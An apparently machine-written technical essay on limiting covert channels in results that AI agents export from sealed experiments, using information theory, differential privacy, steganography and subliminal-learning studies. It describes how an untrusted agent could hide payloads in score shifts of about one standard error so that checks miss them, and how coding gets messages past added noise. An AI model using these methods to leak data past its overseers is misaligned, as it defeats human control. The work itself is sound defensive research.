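# Adding random noise to exported experimental results, compared with differential privacy

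## Why noise is added to results leaving a sealed experiment

Adding noise to numerical results is a defence against messages hidden in them. A trusted program adds a random amount to each number an untrusted program produces, and releases only the sum. Official statisticians use a related method to protect the privacy of people whose data is used in published tables. Noise addition may also be useful in AI research, when AI agents run experiments inside closed computer systems and people outside need to read the results.

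### The sealed experiment

Developers close these systems off because they do not fully trust the agents inside. In *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), OpenAI described offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models, and noted that models in development may not have finished their safety training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers who face state-level attackers, puts experiments run by AI models in confined environments on a network with no outside connection. Its main barrier to theft is a hardware cap on the traffic leaving the enclaves that hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Weights are so large that copying them out under the cap would take impractically long, but a table of scores is small enough to pass, along with anything hidden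 in it. The draft does not yet contain measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI.

Take an invented case. An agent trains three variants of a language model and compares them with a baseline. Each of the four models answers its own random draw of 1,600 test questions, and the agent hands over this table for release:

| Model | Correct answers out of 1,600 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,280 | 80.00% |
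| Variant A | 1,344 | 84.00% |
| Variant B | 1,304 | 81.50% |
| Variant C | 1,268 | 79.25% |

The agent is the sender, since it produces the results and may hide a message, called the payload, in them. The receiver is whoever reads the table and tries to recover the payload, such as a human accomplice or another AI system. The exporter is a trusted program that adds noise after the sender has finished and before anything leaves the experiment. The order matters because a sender that saw the noise first could correct for it.

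Suppose the sender reports 80.50% for the baseline instead of 80.00%. Another draw of 1,600 questions could easily have produced that score, so a reader who cannot rerun the experiment has no reason to doubt it. The sender has similar freedom to alter any result that depends partly on chance.

### From confinement to capacity

The problem predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He listed the bill for using the program as one possible leak, because the owner has to get a copy and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

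Lampson proposed eliminating leakage through masking, in which the customer works out the bill and the service can only accept or refuse it, much as with a purchase order. For the table of scores, masking would mean that a trusted program marks the answers and computes the accuracies itself. This only partly helps, because the agent trained the models and so still influenced the true scores. Lampson also offered a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit how much information the channel can carry. Adding noise is one way to do that.

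In Lampson's paper, a covert channel is a path not intended to pass information, such as the load that a program puts on the machine. He counted the bill as a legitimate channel. Later writers use the term more widely. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, applies it to data that an AI agent hides in the content of ordinary messages. In this wider sense, a table of scores contains a covert channel whenever the sender can choose any part of it that the experiment should have determined.

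*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's setting to AI agents, with a customer who can check only that the bill is roughly plausible. Readers of the accuracy table are in much the same position. The customer's only guarantee is that the leak is no larger than the channel's capacity times the number of messages. This limits the number of bits leaked but not the harm, since one well-chosen bit may be enough to do damage.

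A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. A choice among 32 equally likely values carries five bits, because 2⁵ = 32. In the table, each test question is worth a sixteenth of a percentage point, so a sender who can place a score anywhere in a window two points wide can choose among 32 values. Without noise, each score can carry 5 bits and the four scores together can carry 20, which is enough to identify one entry in a list of a million.

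Mutual information is the number of bits that a noisy report reveals, on average, about what went in. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a careless clerk reports the result wrongly 11% of the time. Before the report, the listener is missing one bit. Afterwards some doubt remains, because this may be one of the wrong reports, and information theory measures that doubt by its entropy, H:

H(0.11) = −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits

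So the report carries 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits of information. In general, the mutual information between an input X and an output Y is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the total uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty due to noise alone.

This figure depends on how the sender uses the channel. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same clerk's report carries only about 0.2 bits, since the listener could have guessed most of the results. Capacity is the largest mutual information possible under any choice of inputs. For the careless clerk it is half a bit, reached when the coin is fair. Someone defending a channel should work with capacity because they do not know what code the sender will use.

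Even if each exported number can carry only half a bit, a sender with a suitable code and enough numbers can get a message through almost free of error at any rate below capacity. Lampson had already applied this idea to confinement, noting that coding will get information out reliably however faint the program's effect on the system, provided that the effect is not zero, though it may take a long time. The same theory also gives a minimum number of transmissions, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) includes a bound of this type for messages from AI models. At half a bit per number, a 128-bit encryption key needs at least about 256 numbers. Noise therefore slows a message down, but stops it only if the sender runs out of numbers to export.

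In 1987 Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, brought this theory into computer security. The security models of the time could show whether information flowed from one user of a computer to another, but not how much. Millen treated the whole machine as a noisy channel between the two users and took its capacity, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication defines it, as the size of the leak. His worked example is a machine with two states that flips whenever any user gives it an input. The receiver sees only the current state, so the inputs of everybody else act as noise on the sender's. If q is the probability that the others' inputs cancel out, the capacity is

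C = 1 − H(q)

This is one bit when the other users are perfectly predictable, half a bit at q = 0.11, and zero when q is one half. The value of zero holds only if the receiver neither knows nor controls what the other users do. In a sealed experiment, the exporter's noise takes the place of those users, so it gives no protection if the receiver can predict or subtract it.

### What the readers need from the table

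People outside want the table so they can see whether any variant beats the baseline. The effect size is the variant's score minus the baseline's, which is 4 points for variant A and 1.5 points for variant B. Some of that difference may be luck in the draw of questions. The standard error, s, is the typical size of this luck in one score. For an accuracy a on n questions, it equals √(a(1 − a)/n), so with a = 0.8 and n = 1,600, s is one percentage point. The difference between two scores includes luck from both, so its standard error is larger, about 1.4 points.

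Variant A's lead is nearly three of these standard errors. If A were no better than the baseline, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about three experiments out of 1,000. This probability, 0.003, is the p-value. For variant B the p-value is 0.28, so chance could easily explain the entire 1.5-point difference. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

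A test can also miss a real effect, and its power is the probability that it detects one. Even without added noise, an experiment of this size is poor at detecting small improvements. It gives a significant result about 84% of the time if a variant's true advantage is 4 points, but only about 19% of the time if the advantage is 1.5 points.

The exporter's noise adds to the random variation from sampling. It makes every score less exact and lowers the power of every comparison, and it blurs the payload in the same way. Whoever sets the noise therefore has to find out whether any level is high enough to block a payload but low enough for the science. Such a level may exist, because a careful sender hides a payload in shifts that sampling variation could explain, about the size of s or smaller, while a well-planned experiment looks for differences several times larger. But the range of workable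 levels disappears when the effect that matters is small, or when the sender can spread a payload over very many numbers.

### Differential privacy

The best-developed theory of adding noise to published numbers is differential privacy, which dates from 2006. It is a guarantee about a procedure for releasing results, and in words it means that changing one record in the data hardly changes the probability of any output. Write M for the procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ in a single record. Then, for every set S of possible outputs,

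Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one record can make an output at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1, about 2.72 times. A common looser version adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side.

Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, treat the procedure as a noisy channel and restate the guarantee as a limit on how well a snooper can test which of the two datasets produced the output. Their inequalities imply that at ε = 1, a snooper who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the record no more than about 14% of the time when it is there. That 14% is the power of the snooper's test, the same quantity that was 84% for the 4-point improvement. Privacy officers want power to be low for any one person, even though researchers want it high for the effect under study.

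Differential privacy was built for a trusted curator, such as a census office, that holds data on many people and wants to publish statistics without exposing any of them. Sarwate and colleagues note that its most prominent use so far was in the tabulations of the 2020 US census. The literature on AI agents mostly discusses it for the same purpose. For example, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such agents, presents differential privacy as a formal bound on how much an aggregate release reveals about an individual.

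In a sealed experiment, unlike the usual differential privacy setting, the suspected leaker is the party that computes and sends the statistics. The records are test questions, which may need no protection. One question moves a score by a sixteenth of a point, but the sender might be able to move it by a whole point, so noise that hides a question can leave the sender's hidden message perfectly readable. The differential privacy inequality can be applied to any protected unit, including everything the sender controls, but protecting that much requires much more noise.

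### Noise on the outputs of AI agents so far

Several papers from 2026 add randomness to what AI agents send out, mostly for purposes other than stopping a dishonest agent. Rani (2026), *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, adds Gaussian noise to an honest agent's price offers to protect it from a counterparty trying to infer the user's budget. In simulated negotiations, three kinds of attacker estimated the budget correctly 82% to 83% of the time without noise and 33% to 40% with it, while always guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded about 10% of the time. The share of successful negotiations fell from 97.0% to 90.4%. The attackers had trained on offers without noise, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. The noise also shrinks to zero by the last round, when the planned offer equals the budget, so a negotiation that runs its full length reveals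 the budget.

In *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, Yang and Zhu (2026) get their noise from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They bound how much a message can reveal about one record in a company database, and the bound loosens in proportion to the message's length. Their method also assumes that the agent cooperates. An agent trying to send out hidden information cannot be relied on to add noise to its own messages, so the exporter has to be a separate program.

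Two designs allow for an agent that leaks on purpose. *AgenticOS* (2026), a plan for an operating system for agents, accepts that covert channels cannot be eliminated and aims to slow them by limiting rates and padding outputs to a fixed size with random data. This padding does not change the reported values. Metere comes closer to the calculation an exporter needs by measuring the mutual information between the bits that test programs hid and the bits that a receiver recovered, but does so for text, images and sound.

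No published study appears to have measured how many bits of payload survive when noise is added to an AI agent's research results, or how many real effects the noise hides. The closest work is probably *GrayShield* (2026), which derives the capacity left in a model's weights after a defensive scrambling step, but nobody reads weights as a scientific finding. Anyone setting the noise level now has to borrow results from information theory, official statistics, medicine and computer security, and check whether each still holds when the program that produced the numbers is untrusted.

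## Deciding what the sender can change and how many bits would do harm

Whoever sets the noise first needs to know how far the sender can shift a result without anyone noticing, and how many leaked bits would do harm. Noise that is enough against a sender who can change only the last digits does almost nothing against one who can make up the whole number. A limit on leaked bits that protects an encryption key may still let through a yes-or-no answer.

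### How far the sender can shift a result

How much the sender can change a result depends on what somebody checks. For example, the baseline score in the table is 80.00% on 1,600 questions, with a standard error of one percentage point.

If nobody repeats the experiment, which is realistic for a long training run that costs too much to do twice, the sender can invent any score that readers would believe. Readers would question a score of 3%, so the usable range is narrower than 0% to 100%, but a defender has no firm basis for saying how much narrower.

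Re-running the test on a fresh draw of questions makes a large shift easy to detect. Even when the agent is honest, the gap between the reported score and the re-run has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a checker who accepts one false alarm in 20 must tolerate gaps of up to 2.8 points. Under that rule, a shift of one point raises the alarm about 11% of the time, a shift of two points 29%, and a shift of four points 81%. A careful sender therefore stays within about one or two standard errors.

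If a trusted program re-marks the stored answers, it should get almost exactly the same score, so the sender can change only the last digits. If the program allows for two disputed answers in either direction, the sender can report any score from 79.88% to 80.13%.

| What the check allows | Largest shift | Possible scores | Bits without noise | Largest P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score from 0% to 100% | 50 points from the middle | 1,601 | 10.6 | 2,500 |
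| Two standard errors either way | 2 points | 65 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Two disputed answers either way | 0.125 points | 5 | 2.3 | 0.016 |

P is the mean square of the shift, here in squared percentage points, and it is largest when the sender always makes the largest shift the check allows. From the top row to the bottom, the number of bits the sender can send without noise falls by a factor of less than five, while P falls by a factor of 160,000. Once there is noise, the number of bits depends on how large P is compared with the noise. Noise of one percentage point would hide changes to the last digits but barely obscure an invented score.

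Re-running the experiment restrains the sender only if it happens before the results are released, or if the sender cares about being exposed later. Outsiders who repeat the experiment a month after release are too late to stop the payload from getting out.

Checking many results together is stricter than checking them one at a time. If the sender adds shifts with a mean square of s² to 100 scores, the variance of the gaps between reports and re-runs rises by half, from 2s² to 3s². Chance alone would typically change this variance by about 14%, so the tampering would be detectable.

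The sender can get round this by running many more questions inside the sealed environment to find a model's true accuracy, then replacing the measured score with one that looks like another honest draw. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin studied hiding in which the altered values follow exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so no statistical test can tell them apart. They proved that a sender who shares a secret key with the receiver can still send messages at a positive rate. They also identified cases where staying undetectable does not reduce how much the sender can hide, including values spread evenly over their range, as the last digits of a measurement roughly are. Their proofs assume independent draws from a known distribution, which experimental results only approximate. Even so, a defender should assume that the sender can shift a score by about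 one standard error without any statistical test detecting it. An exact replay, with the same questions and random seeds, would remove most of that freedom.

### Why visible sampling error gives no protection

Whenever the sender sees the measured score before it reports one, the exporter cannot add less noise just because sampling error already makes the score vary by a point.

The reason is a theorem that Max Costa published in 1983 under the title "Writing on Dirty Paper". Somebody writes on a sheet covered with spots of dirt, and the reader cannot tell dirt from ink. The writer, however, sees the spots before starting. In the notation of *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (2025), the receiver gets

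Y = X + S + N

Here X is what the sender adds, with a mean square of at most P. S is interference that the sender knows in advance and the receiver does not, and N is Gaussian noise of variance σ² that neither of them knows. Costa showed that the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

In the table of scores, S is the honest result with its sampling error, X is the sender's shift, and N is the exporter's noise. The capacity formula doesn't contain S, so the sender can convey as many bits as it could if S were zero.

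Suppose the sender can shift a score by about one point, and the exporter adds noise of only a tenth of a point because the score already has a sampling error of a full point. If the exporter's owner counted both as noise, they would expect a leak of half a bit per score. But if the sender knows the sampling error in advance, the leak can reach 3.3 bits by Costa's formula.

A sender who tried to cancel the interference would use up the limited amount by which it can change the result. Costa's method avoids this by letting many values stand for the same message, so the sender only has to move the result to a nearby value that stands for its message. Whether the message arrives then doesn't depend on what the honest result was.

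Costa's result holds even though the sampling error of an accuracy score is only roughly Gaussian, because later work extended his proof from Gaussian interference to interference of any distribution, as long as the noise is Gaussian. Rounded results differ because they take only a limited set of values. The general formula for such channels, which *Writing on a Dirty Paper in the presence of Jamming* (2014) reproduces, subtracts the information that the code has to share with the interference, so known interference may reduce how much the sender can transmit. Capacity is also a long-run rate, and a sender with only four scores could not use all of it reliably. I would treat these as small reductions in the leak, too uncertain to factor into the noise level.

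Sampling error does give protection when the sender cannot see it. *Noisy DPC and Application to a Cognitive Channel* (2009) extends Costa's theorem to a sender with a blurred view of the interference. The capacity is then the same as if the receiver had an equally blurred view, so only the part of the interference that cannot be predicted from that view acts as noise. If the blur and the interference have equal variance, half of the interference's variance acts as noise. In AI experiments, a trusted program can therefore draw the test questions after the agent has handed over its models, and mark the answers itself. The agent then cannot know the sampling error, and all of s² adds to the exporter's noise, provided that the receiver cannot work out the error either. The agent still influences the true accuracy, as with Lampson's masking.

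### Wardens who add noise

Steganography means hiding messages in innocent-looking material. In the standard model, two prison inmates may exchange letters that a warden reads. A passive warden only inspects the letters, while an active warden also alters them slightly to spoil any hidden message, as an exporter does by adding noise to results.

*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) argued that capacity depends on the warden's detector as much as on the noise. In one worked example, which is close to a sealed experiment, the warden blocks any signal whose mean square exceeds a threshold c and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the rest. If nothing disturbs the signal before the check, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + c/σ²), which is Costa's formula with the threshold in place of P. Halving the threshold therefore reduces capacity as much as doubling the noise variance,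 without further damaging honest results that pass.

In this model the warden checks before adding noise. Experiments need the same order, with somebody inside checking the exact values first. Suppose instead that only outsiders check, by comparing the published noisy score with their own re-run. They have to allow for the exporter's noise. With noise of three points, the gap between an honest published score and the re-run has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the tolerated gap grows from 2.8 to 6.5 points, which gives the sender more room to shift the score. If the sender always shifts by about one standard error of that gap, P stays larger than σ² however much noise the exporter adds, and each score can carry at least half a bit.

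*Informed stego-systems in active warden context* (Braci, Delpha and colleagues, 2008) tested Costa's idea against a warden who adds Gaussian noise. It compared three hiding methods on simulated signals and on 100 photographs. The simplest left irregularities in the distribution of pixel values that a warden could detect. The other two were better concealed, but one carried less hidden data when the noise was weak and the other carried less when it was strong. The paper concluded that it is hard to achieve both good concealment and good capacity.

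That is mildly encouraging for a defender, but the finding concerns particular methods, and better ones could come closer to Costa's limit. The photographs also had 122,500 pixels each, whereas a table of four scores gives a sender much less room to hide a message and a warden much less data to test. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on experimental results, so the formulas are more likely to apply to them than the measurements are.

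### How many bits would do harm

The limit should be based on the smallest payload that would do real damage. The table below gives some typical payload sizes and the fewest exported values that could deliver each payload almost without error, at two levels of leakage per value. The page of text has 3,000 characters, which take about two bits each after good compression.

| Payload | Bits | Values needed at 0.5 bits each | Values needed at 0.01 bits each |
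|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no signal | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| One name from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 512 | 25,600 |
| Page of text | 6,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| One-megabyte file | 8 million | 16 million | 800 million |

Adding noise is a strong defence against leaking a file, but a weak one against sending a short signal. If an experiment exports 50 numbers a week and each carries half a bit, a sender would need ten weeks to leak the key but could send a yes or a no in the first table.

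A receiver may be content with less than certainty, so the defender also needs to know how the chance of a correct guess depends on the bits. Fano's inequality gives a ceiling. Suppose the payload is one of 2ᵇ equally likely messages, and all the exported values together reveal I bits about it. Then

probability of recovering the payload ≤ (I + 1)/b

For a random 128-bit key and a total leak of 10 bits, this is 11/128, or about 9%.

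Fano's inequality allows a chance as high as 9% for a leak of 10 bits because mutual information is an average. A channel that revealed the entire key 8% of the time and nothing otherwise would also leak about 10 bits on average. An exporter that can only ever release one of 1,024 different tables leaks at most 10 bits too, but the receiver's chance of naming the key is at most one in 2¹¹⁸. Steady noise on every number usually behaves more like the second case, so the real chance is likely to be far below 9%. Fano's inequality is useful because it holds without assuming which case applies.

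The upper bound on the receiver's chance of guessing correctly rises if the receiver can test its guesses, for example by trying keys on an encrypted file. With a trillion tries, about 2⁴⁰, the bound for the same 128-bit key becomes 11/(128 − 40), or 12.5%.

For a yes/no signal, the simple formula gives a number above one, so it doesn't limit the probability of a correct guess. The exact version is 1 − H(p) ≤ I, where p is that probability and H is the entropy function from the previous section.

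| Total leak in bits | Best chance of guessing a yes/no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 89% |

Cutting the leak tenfold cuts the receiver's advantage over a coin toss only about threefold, so very short messages take a lot of noise to block. Limiting four scores to a total of 0.01 bits would take noise about 17 times as large as the change the sender can make, or 17 percentage points if the sender can change a score by one point. In the same case, limiting them to 10 bits would take less than a fifth of a point. Someone who must block a single yes or no should probably look for another defence, or export almost nothing.

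### Rates, totals and short messages

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* set the best-known official limits on covert channels, and expressed them as rates. The criteria were first published in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993). They classed any rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings, but system managers were to have a way to audit any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

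These thresholds are of historical interest only. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. A noiseless table of four scores, released once a week, carries 20 bits, or about 0.00003 bits per second. That rate is far below every threshold, but the 20 bits can still do harm.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to judging a channel by its capacity alone. They described a noiseless channel where the first symbol takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Each symbol carries one bit, so a four-bit message arrives perfectly after 15 ticks. But because the time per bit keeps doubling, the long-run rate tends to zero, so the capacity is zero. A cruder example of theirs, a channel that passes 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that, also has zero capacity.

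They proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. The system's owner specifies the length of message that may leak, the time it may leak in, and its fidelity, and tightens these limits when the secrets become more sensitive. They did not recommend any figures for the limits.

The objection is right about rates, but an exporter can meet it by capping the total number of bits. In both examples the rate is zero because the bits are divided by a time that grows without limit. The total is 4 bits in the first 15 ticks of one channel and 100 bits in the first tick of the other. For exported results, the owner adds up the capacities of all the values the sender will ever release. If the noise on each value is independent, the information that gets out cannot exceed this sum, even when there is only one value. A total is still a poor measure of fidelity, so for very short payloads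 it is better to cap the chance of a correct guess. A limit in the spirit of Moskowitz and Kang might let a one-bit signal through with at most 56% reliability over the whole life of the project. By Fano's inequality, this means a total of about 0.01 bits.

### Payloads that nobody encoded

So far the payload has been a message that one party encodes and another decodes. Another AI model can also pick up traits by training on numbers, without anyone encoding or decoding a message. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

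Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and ask the student about its favourite animal. In one of their runs, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

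Animal preferences are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a task environment transferred, though the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new training tasks tested.

Studies disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the small add-on network they trained in place of the full model, and that it vanished when they trained the full model. It also depended on context: the student that chose wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when they removed the standard opening instruction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full training, using a different optimiser, and weak transfer between unrelated models. Among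 students that beat every control, the target animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by less than one point when they shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data.

No published test appears to have added random noise to the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues came closest. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any link to the prompt. In three versions of Pythia, a small model, the new lists passed on 40% to 92% as much preference as the originals. In four models from another family, OLMo, they passed on 5% to 36%. The Pythia figures are somewhat inflated because the new lists held about ten numbers, while the teacher's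 lists held only about one. When the researchers cut the new lists to a single number, the share for one animal in the main Pythia model fell from 62% to 29%.

Scrambling the order is therefore not enough, because much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Two further results suggest that adding noise would help. When Tang and colleagues reassigned the frequencies to other numbers of the same length, transfer fell nearly to the level of the controls in five of six comparisons. Mixing in numbers from an unbiased model also weakened transfer. Gaussian noise would spread the frequencies over neighbouring numbers, which should have a similar effect if the noise is wide enough, but this is an untested guess.

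In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights of a shared model and made both teacher and student from it. The paper reports that the noise made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This result has no direct bearing on an exporter, who adds noise to the results being sent.

The amount of data also matters. Choosing one animal out of 100 takes fewer than seven bits. If noise limited each number to a thousandth of a bit, 10,000 lists of ten numbers could still carry 100 bits in total. Whether a student would pick up a signal this faint is unknown, but a per-number limit that is safe for a table of scores does not guarantee safety for a large dataset.

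Rewording does not reliably remove the signal either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicted the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, also found that paraphrasing often failed. They had more success penalising the student early in training for drifting from its original behaviour, then relaxing the penalty. With number lists, this cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. Only the people training the student can apply this defence, so anyone who owns an exporter and releases large sets of numbers needs to know whether anybody plans to train a model on them.

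## Calculating how much a noisy number can carry

A defender who can estimate how far the sender can shift a number can use information theory to calculate the noise needed to keep the total leak within a chosen limit. The main formula comes from the study of telephone and radio signals. It also applies to exported results because it assumes only that the noise is added to the number and is independent of the sender's input. An exporter that adds the noise after the sender has finished meets both conditions.

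### The Gaussian formula

The sender shifts a result by X, the exporter adds noise N with variance σ², and the receiver sees Y = X + N. The equation omits the honest result because, by Costa's theorem, it need not reduce the leak. The limit below would hold even if the receiver knew the honest result and subtracted it.

The entropy of a continuous quantity is easier to understand as a width. A number spread evenly over w points has an entropy of log₂ w. The effective width of any other distribution is the width of the even spread with the same entropy. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the effective width is √(2πe) × σ, or about 4.13σ.

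Once X is known, the only uncertainty left in Y is the noise, so the mutual information is

I(X;Y) = log₂ (effective width of Y ÷ effective width of N)

The exporter sets the width of the noise, and the sender tries to make Y as wide as possible. If the sender's shifts have a mean square of at most P, the variance of Y is at most P + σ², since independent variances add. A Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so Y can be at most 4.13 × √(P + σ²) wide. The sender reaches that width by making its own shifts Gaussian. The factor of 4.13 cancels, which leaves

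C = log₂ (√(P + σ²) ÷ σ) = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

Claude Shannon derived this result in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He expressed it as W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second for a signal of bandwidth W, where N is the noise power. Such a signal amounts to 2W separate numbers per second, so each number can carry ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

The capacity depends only on the ratio of P to σ², so the units cancel as long as both use the same ones. The 1 inside the logarithm is the noise variance divided by itself, and it makes the capacity zero when the sender can't vary the number and P is therefore zero. The ½ converts the ratio of variances into a ratio of standard deviations.

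| Noise, as a multiple of √P | Bits per number | Numbers needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 221 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 512 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 0.0072 | 36,000 |

Doubling the noise removes only about one bit per number when the noise is small. When the noise is several times larger than √P, the capacity is close to 0.72 × P/σ², so doubling the noise cuts it to about a quarter.

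The leak is just as sensitive to P, which is usually the least certain figure in the calculation. Suppose the exporter adds enough noise to limit the leak to 0.01 bits per number, assuming the sender can shift results by one standard error. If the sender can shift them by three, the leak is about 0.085 bits.

### Why noise slows a payload but does not stop it

The capacity is above zero whenever P is, however large the noise. To use it, the sender needs an error-correcting code, which spreads a payload over many numbers so that the receiver can recover it despite errors in individual numbers.

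The simplest code repeats the same yes-or-no answer across many numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5√P, and the sender shifts each result up by √P for "yes" or down by √P for "no". A receiver who can subtract the honest result guesses correctly 58% of the time from a single number. Averaging n numbers divides the noise's standard deviation by √n, so the receiver is right 98% of the time with 100 numbers and wrong about three times in 100,000 with 400.

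Repetition wastes most of the channel's capacity. Sending ten bits with 400 repetitions each takes 4,000 numbers. At this noise level the capacity is 0.028 bits per number, so a good code that tolerated some errors could in principle send the same ten bits with little more than 350 numbers. Long payloads would also need about 36 numbers per bit.

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* shows why better codes exist. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of random-looking sequences, one for each possible payload, and the receiver picks the sequence closest to what arrived. The gap between the right sequence and any wrong one grows in proportion to the number of results, while the noise disturbs the comparison only in proportion to the square root of that number. With long enough sequences, the receiver nearly always picks the right one if the list is short enough to keep the rate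 below C. Above C, some fixed share of errors is unavoidable.

The sender can get close to C only if its shifts have the statistical properties of random noise, so an efficient code leaves no pattern for a defender to look for.

### A tighter limit for scores with a fixed range

A benchmark score must be between 0 and 100, but the Gaussian formula doesn't include this limit. If nobody can check a score, the sender can move it up to A = 50 points from the middle, so P is at most 2,500. With noise of one point, the formula gives ½ log₂(2,501), or 5.6 bits.

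That figure is too high, because the sender can reach a mean square of 2,500 only by always reporting 0 or 100. A choice between two values carries at most one bit. To send more, the sender has to use scores nearer the middle, which lowers the mean square.

McKellips published a better limit in 2004 for a sender that must stay within ±A:

C ≤ log₂(1 + 2A/√(2πeσ²))

Thangaraj, Kramer and Böcherer (2015), in *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels*, derived it again by a different method. They guess how the noisy outputs are distributed, then measure how far the true output distribution for each possible input departs from that guess. The largest departure is an upper limit on capacity for any guess, and a good guess gives a tight limit. Their guess is flat between −A and A, with half of a bell curve at each end for outputs that the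 noise pushes outside that range.

The formula is again a ratio of widths. The flat part is 2A wide and the two half-curves together add 4.13σ, so the output is at most 2A + 4.13σ wide, and the noise is 4.13σ wide. For the score from 0 to 100 with noise of one point, the limit is log₂(1 + 100/4.13), or 4.7 bits.

The true capacity is barely lower. *Volume-Based Lower Bounds to the Capacity of the Gaussian Channel* (Merhav and Shamai, 2025) gives lower limits that depend on the size of the set of allowed inputs. For a single range of width 2A, the basic version is ½ log₂(1 + (2A)²/(2πeσ²)), or 4.60 bits here. The upper limit before rounding is 4.66 bits, so the two limits are within 0.06 bits of each other. Noise of one point reduces the 1,601 possible scores to the equivalent of about 25 that a receiver can tell apart.

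Both limits are valid, so the exporter's owner can calculate both and use the smaller. The bounded formula gives the smaller limit when A is more than about 1.26σ, and the Gaussian formula with P = A² does when the noise is heavier. Thangaraj and colleagues also refined the limit for intermediate noise, bringing it within 0.1 bits of the true capacity at every noise level. Rassouli and Clerckx (2016), in *An Upper Bound for the Capacity of Amplitude-Constrained Scalar AWGN Channel*, narrowed the gap to 0.002 bits over part of the range. These refinements are too small to affect the choice of noise, because A is known only roughly.

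The next table applies the smaller of the two limits to the three kinds of check from the previous section.

| What the check allows | Noise of 0.1 points | Noise of 1 point | Noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score from 0 to 100 | 7.9 bits | 4.7 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Two points either way | 3.4 bits | 0.98 bits | 0.028 bits |
| 0.125 points either way | 0.68 bits | 0.011 bits | 0.0001 bits |

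Noise of ten points would ruin most comparisons between models, but a score that nobody can check can still carry nearly two bits of information. Better checking often reduces the leak more than heavier noise would.

### Which shape of noise leaks least

The exporter can choose the shape of the noise as well as its size. For a given variance, Gaussian noise lets the least information through when the sender's only limit is a mean square of P. Communications engineers call it the worst case because they want the message to get through.

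*Entropy Inequalities and Gaussian Comparisons* (Aras and Courtade, 2022) states the classical result as a game scored by mutual information, which the sender tries to maximize and the exporter tries to minimize. The sender picks a distribution of shifts with a mean square of at most P, and the exporter picks a distribution of noise with a mean square of at most σ². Gaussian noise limits the sender to ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits whatever the shifts, and Gaussian shifts guarantee the sender at least that many bits whatever the noise. These two choices form a saddle point, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

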